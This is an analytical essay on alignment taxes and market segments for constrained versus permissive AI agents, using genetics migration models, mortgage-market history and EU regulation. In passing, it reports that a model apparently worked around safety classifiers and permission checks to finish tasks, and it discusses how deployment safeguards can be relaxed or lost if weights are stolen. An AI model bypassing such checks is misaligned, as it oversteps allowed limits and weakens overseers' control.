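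Fable and Mythos share their weights, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of an alignment tax. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8 per cent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scored 60.9 per cent, a tax of about 8 per cent. In November Anthropic replaced the pair with version 5.2. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6 and 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific work, a tax of about 1 per cent. The tests are different, so these figures don't show that the tax is shrinking, but they do suggest that it mainly affects security and biology researchers and would make little difference to a debt collector.

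Anthropic has also been making Fable interrupt its users less. The company expected about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 60 per cent drop in cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2. If both figures applied to the same users, those users would now see about a sixth as many blocks as in June. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. But part of the first drop came from relaxing the constraint itself, by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software.

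Anthropic charges the same price per token for Fable 5.2 and the more permissive Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers have to apply for Mythos, and by default they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models so that it could release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. Fable can reach the larger market because of its constraint, whereas the honest debt collector's constraint confines it to the smaller one.

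Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that Anthropic announced in June 2025, is even more permissive. Only customers who work in classified environments can use it. Anthropic said that these models refuse less often when handling classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents. Even so, Anthropic would not give up the last two limits in its contract with the Pentagon.

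### OpenAI's tiers

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version reviews and repairs code but refuses tasks such as writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

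OpenAI has since sorted customers through a programme called Daybreak. The company considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and says that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may use the extra abilities only for systems they own or have permission to test, and can't pass them on to their own customers.

| Version | Who can use it | What differs |
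|---|---|---|
| Standard Astra | Customers without special approval | Ordinary refusals |
| Astra with Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Ordinary refusals, unless the organisation also has Red approval |
| Astra with Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals for authorised security work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Businesses with Red approval and a further approval for this model | A model trained for security work |

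The last row is closer to a specialist than to a second form of Astra. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows why a developer might need a specialist. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, with the usual screening around the model and 2 per cent without it, so most of the refusals came from the model itself. OpenAI then trained a new version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95 per cent.

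Biologists would call this a limit of plasticity, since OpenAI could not turn the same model into the permissive form just by removing the screening. Sol did better than the specialist at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, though, apparently because the specialist sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. The specialist's advantage seems larger in the next generation. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

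### A constraint that can be switched off

A developer that sells both kinds of agent can keep the constrained one on the market as long as it has enough customers to justify its upkeep, even if the permissive one sells better. A fall in the constrained agent's sales doesn't threaten the company, and the constrained version of the next model can be as capable as the permissive one because both come from the same training run. A developer that sells only constrained agents has less revenue and could fall further behind with each generation.

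The protection is also easier to remove. Anthropic could offer Mythos to every Fable customer without further training, since the two have the same weights. OpenAI's limit is controlled by settings. According to its help page, Daybreak's reduced refusals stay off, even after approval, until an administrator enables them and, in the company's coding app, the user turns on a toggle. A developer can restore a limit just as quickly, or withdraw the permissive version from a single customer who abuses it.

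Limits outside the weights, such as classifiers, work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. A thief who copied the weights of Fable would have Mythos, with whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into it but without the classifiers. Anthropic also found cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few similar incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

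The developer also has to sort its customers, but it has only weak commercial reasons to do this well. In the worked example, if keeping two versions costs 3 per cent, the plastic developer still spreads when it gives the wrong agent to as many as 29 per cent of lenders. Mistakenly approving a customer for a model that writes exploits could harm a hospital far more than it harms the developer. Some customers also do not want strict sorting. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

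A shared training budget can also put pressure on safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees cyberdefense sales as a critical source of revenue. If those customers influence what the next general model learns, every copy will be better at breaking into systems, and the safeguards must improve to keep up. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for this reason, accepting that it would block some harmless requests. Training a specialist could keep some dangerous skills out of the general model, but Astra reached the Critical level without being a specialist.

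### When the company survives and the limit doesn't

A developer can also relax a limit for all its customers at once. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On 26 February the company refused to give up its two limits on military use, despite serious consequences.

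Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, that tests for dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced the old promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. In September it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The old policy might also have allowed that release, but the new one relies much more on disclosure.

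The first reason resembles the replacement logic that Dewatripont and Tirole criticised. Their answer, that an ethical supplier can charge less, doesn't help much here, because a developer that stops training has no new model to discount. The stronger objection is that a promise to pause only when ahead may never take effect. If two developers are level and both make this promise, neither pauses, even if both would rather slow down. A promise to pause if the other does would at least give them a way to stop together.

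Anthropic is still growing, but the unconditional promise is gone, and no customer had to leave for a competitor first.

### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of pressure with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

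The player who had gone further won 100 units of money, or the two split the prize if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 103. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player would earn about 5 units by always choosing Safe and about 27 by always choosing Unsafe too.

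| Comparison | Effect on Unsafe choices | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 90% rather than 60% | Almost none (0.03 standard deviations) | Planned in advance; not significant |
| Maximum risk of 10% rather than 60% | More frequent (0.34 standard deviations) | p = 0.049; the 10% group was a later addition |
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | Odds about 2.3 times as high | p < 0.001; exploratory |
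| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | Odds 1.2 to 1.3 times as high | Significant in one of three analyses; exploratory |
| Player was one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | Odds 21 to 26% lower | Significant in one of two analyses; exploratory |

Neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference, and participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The other results come from looking for patterns afterwards. One figure caption reverses the direction of the difference between the 10 per cent group and the others, but the regressions support the direction in the table.

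The paper's title rests on its weakest result. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern weakened or even reversed. There is better evidence that players copy their rivals. The odds ratio of 2.3 would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. But this effect is smaller in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. There the ratio is about 1.3 after a player's own Safe choice and is not quite significant.

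The experiment also used online volunteers playing for small sums, who may behave differently from an AI company's board. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how readily people would endanger outsiders to keep up. The single prize heavily penalizes restraint, because a lead of half a step wins as much as a long one. A developer that can support itself by selling to regulated lenders while a rival wins the open segment is under less pressure to race. Repeating the game with a separate prize for each segment would show whether this weaker pressure is enough to stop players from copying an unsafe rival.

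## What happens when segment boundaries weaken

A developer that supports itself by selling to regulated lenders depends on those lenders choosing agents by their own rules. But a regulated bank may use some agents because they succeeded in other markets. An employee might draft letters to borrowers with the chatbot she uses at home, or the bank might buy an agent because every online shop already uses it. Levene's model covers the extreme case, in which all segments mix completely in every period. An older model covers a segment whose boundary is only partly open.

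### An island next to a mainland

On a hypothetical island of dark rock, dark lizards hide from birds better than pale ones do. The nearby mainland is sandy and has only pale lizards, a few of which drift across on logs every year. Birds keep eating pale lizards on the island, but more keep arriving. In 1930, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the conditions under which the local type survives this migration. *The limits to parapatric speciation 3* describes the usual model, in which migrants arrive at a rate m per individual per generation and none go back, so the island never affects the mainland.

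Here the regulated lenders are the island. The mainland is the much larger open segment, which for now contains only unconstrained agents. In each period, a constrained share of p becomes p·w / (p·w + 1 − p), as in Levene's model. Lenders then replace a fraction m of all their agents with agents from outside. This fraction is the leakage. Since none of the newcomers is constrained,

new p = (1 − m) × p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

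When constrained agents are rare, each period multiplies their share by about (1 − m) × w. They recover if that number is above 1, which means

m < 1 − 1/w

Below this limit, their share settles at 1 − m·w / (w − 1).

| w in the regulated segment | Leakage limit | Constrained share at m = 0.05 | At m = 0.1 | At m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 23% | 78% | 57% | 13% |
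| 1.6 | 38% | 87% | 73% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 93% | 85% | 70% |

At w = 1.3, spending on an unconstrained agent grows only 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 times as much as spending on a constrained one, a 23 per cent handicap. Constrained agents last as long as leakage is below this handicap. *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* gives the same rule for genes, where an island loses a locally useful variant once migration exceeds the strength of local selection.

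w and m must describe the same length of time. If w is 1.3 over a year, it is about 1.022 over a month, so constrained agents disappear if outsiders replace more than 2.2 per cent of the segment's agents each month.

### A decline that looks like survival

Suppose w is 1.3 per quarter and leakage is 5 per cent, so constrained agents hold 78 per cent of the regulated segment. If leakage then rises to 25 per cent, just above the limit, their share falls to about 37 per cent within a year, 20 per cent after two and a half years and 4 per cent after ten years. The decline slows because constrained agents have more rivals to take contracts from as they become rarer. When they are rare, their share can grow by nearly 30 per cent a quarter before leakage, which almost makes up for the loss. Their share is then multiplied by about 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 each quarter, so it halves about every 27 quarters.

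An examiner at that stage would find that lenders still preferred constrained agents whenever they compared them with unconstrained ones. The constrained share might slip from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent over a year, which few people would notice. Even a share of 13 per cent is hard to interpret. It is the stable level when leakage is 20 per cent, but a segment with 25 per cent leakage also passes through 13 per cent as it declines, and loses less than one percentage point in the next quarter. To tell a stable segment from a declining one, the examiner would have to measure leakage by finding out how each agent entered the segment.

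A steady share of constrained agents can also mislead, because it may depend on new ones arriving from outside the segment. Suppose one in ten of the agents outside is constrained. At 25 per cent leakage, constrained agents then settle at 26 per cent of the regulated segment. The regulated lenders' preference raises their share well above the outside level, but they would still disappear if no more of them came in from outside.

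### Several constraints in one agent

*Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* models island and mainland populations, which usually differ in many genes. If only a few genes matter, the locally useful variants become steadily rarer as migration increases, but if many matter, the variants become only slightly rarer at first and then collapse once migration passes a critical rate. The local variants persist under more migration in the second case because newcomers carry many unsuitable genes, which selection removes together before interbreeding can separate them.

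Constraints can help one another persist in the same way. Suppose regulated lenders value a ban on false threats, a complete log of messages and human approval of each repayment plan, and each constraint alone gives an agent a w of 1.1. An agent with all three has a w of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 against an outsider with none, so the combination persists at leakage of up to 25 per cent.

Developers can copy parts of agents. If a developer gives an agent that keeps good logs a prompt that pressures borrowers, lenders might not reject the whole agent, and each rule then has to survive by itself with a limit of 9 per cent. Regulators could make weak rules last longer by approving agents as a whole and treating a new prompt as a new agent. In the genetic model, this protection also means the collapse comes with little warning.

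### Staff who bring their own tools

In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Both companies sell AI products, and some employers presumably didn't mind, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on unapproved use. Employers have sometimes lost control of how staff use AI. In 2023, Samsung barred staff from using tools such as ChatGPT on company devices after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT.

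Strict regulation doesn't prevent employees from using convenient outside tools. In September 2022, American regulators fined a group of large Wall Street firms about $1.8 billion in total because employees had for years discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms didn't record. Record-keeping rules required the firms to keep those messages. The case is only an analogy, since messaging apps are not AI agents.

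A bank's list of its AI systems would not show this kind of leakage. If w is 1.3 and staff move a tenth of the work each quarter to outside chatbots, constrained agents end up doing 57 per cent of the work, while the bank's list still includes only honest agents.

The borrower may not be much worse off, because a consumer chatbot might well refuse to write a false threat. The model's assumption that every newcomer is unconstrained is therefore too pessimistic here. But nobody at the bank chose the chatbot for how it treats borrowers, and the bank doesn't have the messages, so an examiner can't review them.

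### Models that last six weeks

Use of a typical AI model peaks within four weeks of launch, and models have a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). These figures come from Vercel's November 2026 index, which covers customers of its gateway, mostly software teams. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's comparison of AI models with other software, reports that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40 per cent of their customers. The most loyal groups are near the top of that range after five months. Business software keeps roughly 90 per cent over the same period, on an assumption that Tunguz calls aggressive.

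A regulated lender that replaces one honest agent with a better honest agent has kept to its segment's rules, so that replacement isn't leakage. Only replacements that lenders choose for other reasons count as leakage. The table shows how many of those the segment can withstand if w is 1.3 per quarter.

| Product | What remains | Replaced in a quarter | Replacements that can ignore the segment's rules |
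|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | 90% of customers after five months | 6% | All of them |
| AI models with the most loyal customers | 40% of customers after five months | 42% | 55% |
| AI models on Vercel's gateway | Half of use after six weeks | 78% | 30% |

A lender that ignores its own rules in a third of its choices of AI models may bring leakage up to 23 per cent. Carelessness could never cause that much leakage with ordinary software, because lenders replace so little of it.

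The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because many customers who leave a model move to a newer one from the same developer, which usually keeps most of the same limits. The four most widely used paid models in Vercel's November index all came from Anthropic, including the older Haiku 4.5, which a fifth of teams still used. Fast switching also gives lenders who care about honesty more chances to act on that preference, so speed alone doesn't favour either type.

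Speed becomes a problem when models change faster than lenders can check them. Suppose a bank's independent reviewers need three months to test a model, and by the time they finish, many other customers have switched to a newer one. The bank can keep using older models, shorten the review, or put its limits outside the model. A filter in the bank's own software that blocks any mention of a court keeps working when the bank changes models, whereas a refusal that a developer trained into its model is lost when the bank replaces that model.

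Close substitutes make switching easier. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another in March on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. With a 25-point gap, voters would prefer the leader to the fourth-placed model only about 54 per cent of the time. A lender therefore gives up little by switching suppliers over a lower price or one annoying refusal.

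Usage on Vercel's gateway shifts quickly between developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had under 1 per cent of the gateway's tokens in April and was second only to Anthropic in July. In one month, Google's share of the tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled. High-volume applications use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel. If an application picks a model separately for each message, a rule against false threats holds only when every model it uses follows the rule or the application checks the messages afterwards.

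### The same agent in every sector

A bank, a toy shop and a software company can all buy the same general-purpose agent. Its developer has the strongest reason to improve it for the customers who spend the most, and according to Ramp's figures those are engineering teams. The bank then gets an agent shaped mostly by programmers' choices.

Consumers can also shape a model that regulated buyers use. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users reached people who used it for work as well as those who used it for companionship. A regulated buyer may receive a trait it had no part in selecting.

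Lenormand (2002), in *Gene flow and the limits to natural selection*, a review of how migration holds back local adaptation, notes that migrants tend to move from densely populated areas to sparse ones. Agents probably do the same. Suppose 30 of every 100 agents work for regulated lenders, the other 70 work in the open segment, and 5 per cent of the agents in each segment move to the other every quarter. After one quarter, the regulated segment has lost 1.5 agents and gained 3.5, so newcomers make up 11 per cent of it. That is about five times their 2 per cent share of the open segment, even though agents leave both segments at the same rate.

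### Work that moves outside the rules

A bank that lets in no outside agents can still lose customers to lenders without its rules. Such shifts can be large. Shadow banks don't take deposits, so they fall outside most bank regulation. In the United States, they nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015, according to Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*.

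Buchak and his co-authors studied four new burdens on banks in those years. Banks had to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Regulators tightened the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect loan payments for the loan's owner. Banks also faced lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and some lenders came under the OCC when their previous supervisor closed. Each burden hit some parts of the country harder than others, so the economists could compare regions. In the lecture *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, co-author Seru (2019) explains that banks retreated most where the pressure was greatest, and that shadow banks were most active in the same places.

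Buchak and his co-authors also built a model of the mortgage market, which attributed roughly 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and 30 per cent to better technology, such as online applications. A draft from May 2017 had put the split at up to 55 per cent and 35 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. Regulation mattered more in both versions, and the regional comparisons support that conclusion, but the exact percentages depend on how the model represents lenders and borrowers.

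The shift has lasted. MBA NewsLink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That with Recovery* reports that independent mortgage banks, which are not part of a deposit-taking bank, made 57.8 per cent of mortgage loans in 2025, up from 55.9 per cent in 2024. Using a different measure, *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q* (Ivey, 2025) puts all nonbank lenders at 66.4 per cent of lending in the first quarter of 2025.

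Seru describes similar shifts in other markets. One began with guidance from the three agencies that replaced the model-risk guidance in 2026. In 2013 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC told banks how much debt was acceptable in loans to heavily indebted companies. The guidance kept JPMorgan and Bank of America out of the riskiest deals, and lenders it did not cover took their place. New lending of this kind grew by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2017. The agencies later reversed parts of the guidance after a congressional watchdog found that they had overreached.

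Outsiders can also choose their customers. In student lending, regulators encourage banks to lend broadly in the areas where they have branches. The online lender SoFi had no such obligation and offered low rates to graduates with good incomes and credit histories. A lender with bluffing agents might likewise compete hardest for regulated lenders' most profitable borrowers.

### Where banks kept their customers

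Shadow banks didn't take over every kind of mortgage. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy "conforming" mortgages, which must be below a set size. A lender can sell these loans soon after making them, so it needs little money of its own. Larger "jumbo" mortgages are harder to sell, so lenders usually have to keep them.

*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper, reports that shadow banks gained about 30 percentage points of the conforming market between 2008 and 2017, while banks kept about 80 per cent or more of the jumbo market. The banks' share jumps by 30 points exactly at the size limit that separates the two markets. If banks just suited richer borrowers better, their share would rise gradually with loan size. The jump therefore suggests that funding is the cause, since shadow banks had no deposits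 to fund loans they couldn't sell.

Banks also became more like shadow banks when they ran short of capital, keeping fewer loans and selling more. Developers that lose customers to a less constrained rival could similarly remove a constraint to match it.

### How far the mortgage precedent transfers

Part of the precedent applies directly, because the OCC's new framework for AI agents covers banks the OCC supervises but not independent mortgage companies. If the framework makes agents more expensive for banks, more lending could move to companies whose agents the OCC doesn't review. This would shrink the regulated segment's budget, and so its weight in Levene's model, without changing w or m within the segment.

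The effect may be smaller here. Capital requirements and large lawsuits affect a bank's whole business, whereas a rule against false threats reduces what it collects from borrowers already in arrears. A 10 per cent loss on that part of the business would probably not drive much lending out of banks.

However, the shift may happen faster with AI agents than it did in mortgage lending. Shadow banks gained their 30 percentage points of the conforming market over nine years, about three points a year. A new mortgage company needs licences, staff and credit lines before it can lend, but a company outside the rules that already has customers can install a different agent within weeks.

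The jumbo market suggests that a boundary holds when outsiders lack something they need to do the work. That can be FDA permission, as with software that diagnoses eye disease, or customer data. Seru notes that technology companies had made little headway in European retail banking by 2019, partly because banks held customers' transaction records, though he expected data-sharing rules to change this. Debt collection has no such barrier, because any collector with a borrower's phone number can send a message.

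Rules can also apply to the work instead of the firm. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set standards for the loans they buy, and a loan has to meet those standards whether a bank or a shadow bank makes it. American consumer law also forbids deception by nonbank lenders. A rule about how agents may treat borrowers would therefore be much harder to avoid if it covered every company that writes to borrowers, instead of only those with a banking licence.

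### When the strict standard spreads

Open boundaries can also favour constrained agents. In the worked example, w in the open segment is 0.9. Suppose that each quarter 5 per cent of the agents there come from developers that sell one product everywhere, built to satisfy regulated lenders. The island model then applies in reverse, with unconstrained agents as the local type. Constrained agents settle at half of the open segment, even though its buyers prefer unconstrained ones. If the newcomers replace more than 10 per cent of the segment's agents each quarter, the unconstrained agents disappear.

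The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for how EU rules spread through companies that find it easier to follow one standard worldwide. She set out five conditions for this effect. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, and its government must be able to write and enforce complicated rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must also target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than investors, who can take their money to another country. Finally, companies must find it costly to make different versions for different markets.

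Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act. They added that any changes the rules cause in price or quality must not put off buyers outside the EU, and that the Brussels effect is more likely in a market with a few multinational sellers. They expected companies to follow parts of the proposal worldwide, but their predictions differed by product.

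| Part of the proposal | Would companies follow it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software | Likely | Multinational sellers, and compliance may signal quality |
| Credit scoring and various government uses | Less likely | Sellers tend to serve one region |
| Notices that a person is dealing with AI | A modest chance | Cheap to add everywhere, but also cheap to add only in the EU |
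| Banned uses | Small chance | The ban removes a product instead of changing it |

Of these, credit scoring most resembles the honest agent's market. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning implies that a European rule for lenders would do little for borrowers in Ohio.

A developer will sell two versions of an agent if maintaining the second costs less than the sales it would lose by applying the EU constraint everywhere. Suppose it earns $20 million a year in the EU and $80 million elsewhere, and a separate version for the rest of the world would cost $3 million a year to maintain. If the constraint loses 10 per cent of sales elsewhere, a single global version costs the developer $8 million, so it sells two. If the constraint loses only 2 per cent, a single version costs $1.6 million, so the developer sells that one everywhere. The two choices cost the same when the alignment tax, the share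 of sales lost to the constraint, is 3.75 per cent. If complying with the rules would cost more than the $20 million, the developer can leave the EU.

Companies therefore extend low-cost constraints to other markets but apply expensive ones only where the law requires them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the duties on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be the most likely to spread. Most of these mainly benefit the buyer, who might want them even without a law. A ban on bluffing probably wouldn't spread, because it reduces collections by a tenth and protects someone other than the buyer.

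The cost of a second version also depends on how early in development the constraint is added. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes that a developer has to make at the start of development, after which it must maintain two products in parallel. A limit that comes from the training data would require early forking. But if two versions differ only in their safeguards, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do, a developer could presumably offer one in Europe and the other elsewhere at little cost. The plasticity that protects a constrained product inside its segment therefore also makes the constraint less likely to spread to other segments.

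Rules can also spread when other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were likely to do this and the American federal government was unlikely to, though they thought California might. Companies that already follow a strict rule might lobby for it at home so that their local rivals have to follow it too, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation that had spread this way. A copied law may also have little effect. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which had led to little litigation even in the EU.

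### What developers have done so far

The high-risk duties central to these predictions won't apply before December 2027. But since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed it by the time these requirements took effect. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

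A developer that signs the code tests the model itself and usually sells the same model in Europe and elsewhere, so an American lender gets a model that went through the same assessment. That fits Siegmann and Anderljung's suggestion that this kind of model might spread EU requirements abroad. But several signatories already had policies for testing dangerous abilities, so the EU may have caused only part of their testing.

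Before those duties began, developers also sold regional versions and withheld products. Meta's assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025 with text chat only, about a year and a half after its American launch. Meta's licence for the Llama models it released in September 2024 barred people and companies in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. Meta's main difficulty was with data protection. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases are better evidence of how companies respond to European law in general than of how they respond to the AI Act.

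A local rule can also change a product for everyone. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide, although the Italian order covered only Italian users' data. xAI limited how all users could edit pictures of real people with Grok, but blocked a wider set of images only in countries where they were illegal.

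## How large a segment must be, and how fast it must grow

A segment can fail even if it keeps out every outside agent. Its spending may grow so slowly that its agents stop mattering to the rest of the economy, or the segment may be too small to pay for agents as good as those sold elsewhere.

### A sealed segment that shrinks

Suppose regulated lenders account for 30 per cent of spending on agents and buy only constrained ones, while all other buyers choose unconstrained ones. The lenders' spending grows 5 per cent a year, and other buyers' spending grows 30 per cent. After ten years, the lenders spend 63 per cent more than they did at the start, while the other buyers spend nearly fourteen times what they did. The constrained agents' share of the market has fallen from 30 to about 5 per cent, although no lender has switched.

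The ratio of constrained to unconstrained spending is multiplied by 1.05 / 1.30 = 0.81 each year, as it would be in a uniform market where w is 0.81. The table shows the constrained share if unconstrained spending keeps growing at 30 per cent.

| Growth of the regulated segment per year | Share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
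| 25% | 26% | 22% | 16% |

Dilution is more dangerous if agents can move between segments. In the worked example of Levene's model, where agents mix every period, constrained agents survive only if regulated lenders account for more than 25 per cent of spending. If the lenders' spending grows by 5 per cent a year and the rest of the market's by 30 per cent, the lenders fall below that share after about 14 months. Hard selection, under which budgets follow output, could widen the gap in growth further.

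### Does a 5 per cent share matter?

How large a segment must be, and how fast it must grow, depends on the constraint. A rule against false threats protects the borrowers an honest agent writes to, however many agents bluff elsewhere, and that protection doesn't weaken over time. But a rule against writing code that breaks into computers does little for a hospital if only 5 per cent of agents follow it and the other 95 per cent will attack it.

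A small segment also has less influence over the conditions it operates in. Regulated lenders will compare the price of their own agents with prices in the larger market. If bluffing agents get cheaper every year because their developers have more customers, lenders will have a growing reason to seek exemptions. Engineers will learn their trade on unconstrained agents, and the standard tools and tests will probably suit those agents.

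The rules that protect the segment are also at risk, since developers of unconstrained agents would have about nineteen times as much revenue to spend on lobbying. But small groups sometimes do well in politics. Farmers are a tiny part of the American workforce, yet they have kept their subsidies since the 1930s because they care a great deal about them, while each taxpayer loses little. Banks that had already paid for honest agents might fight as hard to defend a rule that kept out less scrupulous lenders.

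### Paying for a frontier model

Training a model costs the same however many lenders use it. If a segment is too small to cover this cost, developers that sell only to it will fall behind.

Estimates differ on how fast training costs are rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most computation-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), by the same researchers, forecast that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, put the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year.

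In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run to date rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is roughly a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the cost about 65-fold. Developers publish less about their newest models than they used to, so the data may be missing some of the most expensive runs.

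The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that it used a minority of research computing at all three companies it compared, including two small Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and models the company never releases.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a better idea of the whole cost. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the computing bill, about two thirds, went on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that computing costs then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If the split stayed the same, Anthropic is spending about $26 billion a year on developing its models.

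*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue is closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion reported earlier. If regulated buyers provided 30 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue, they would spend about $35 billion a year. In the first half, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, one developer that won every regulated customer would have about $23 billion a year left, slightly too little to match Anthropic's spending on development, even before it paid any researchers.

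The segment's revenue would have to double every year to keep up with frontier costs if they grow at Poleg's rate, and more than triple if they grow at Epoch's. Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing by a factor of four. A segment that grows by 5 per cent a year, or even 30, can't support its own frontier model for long.

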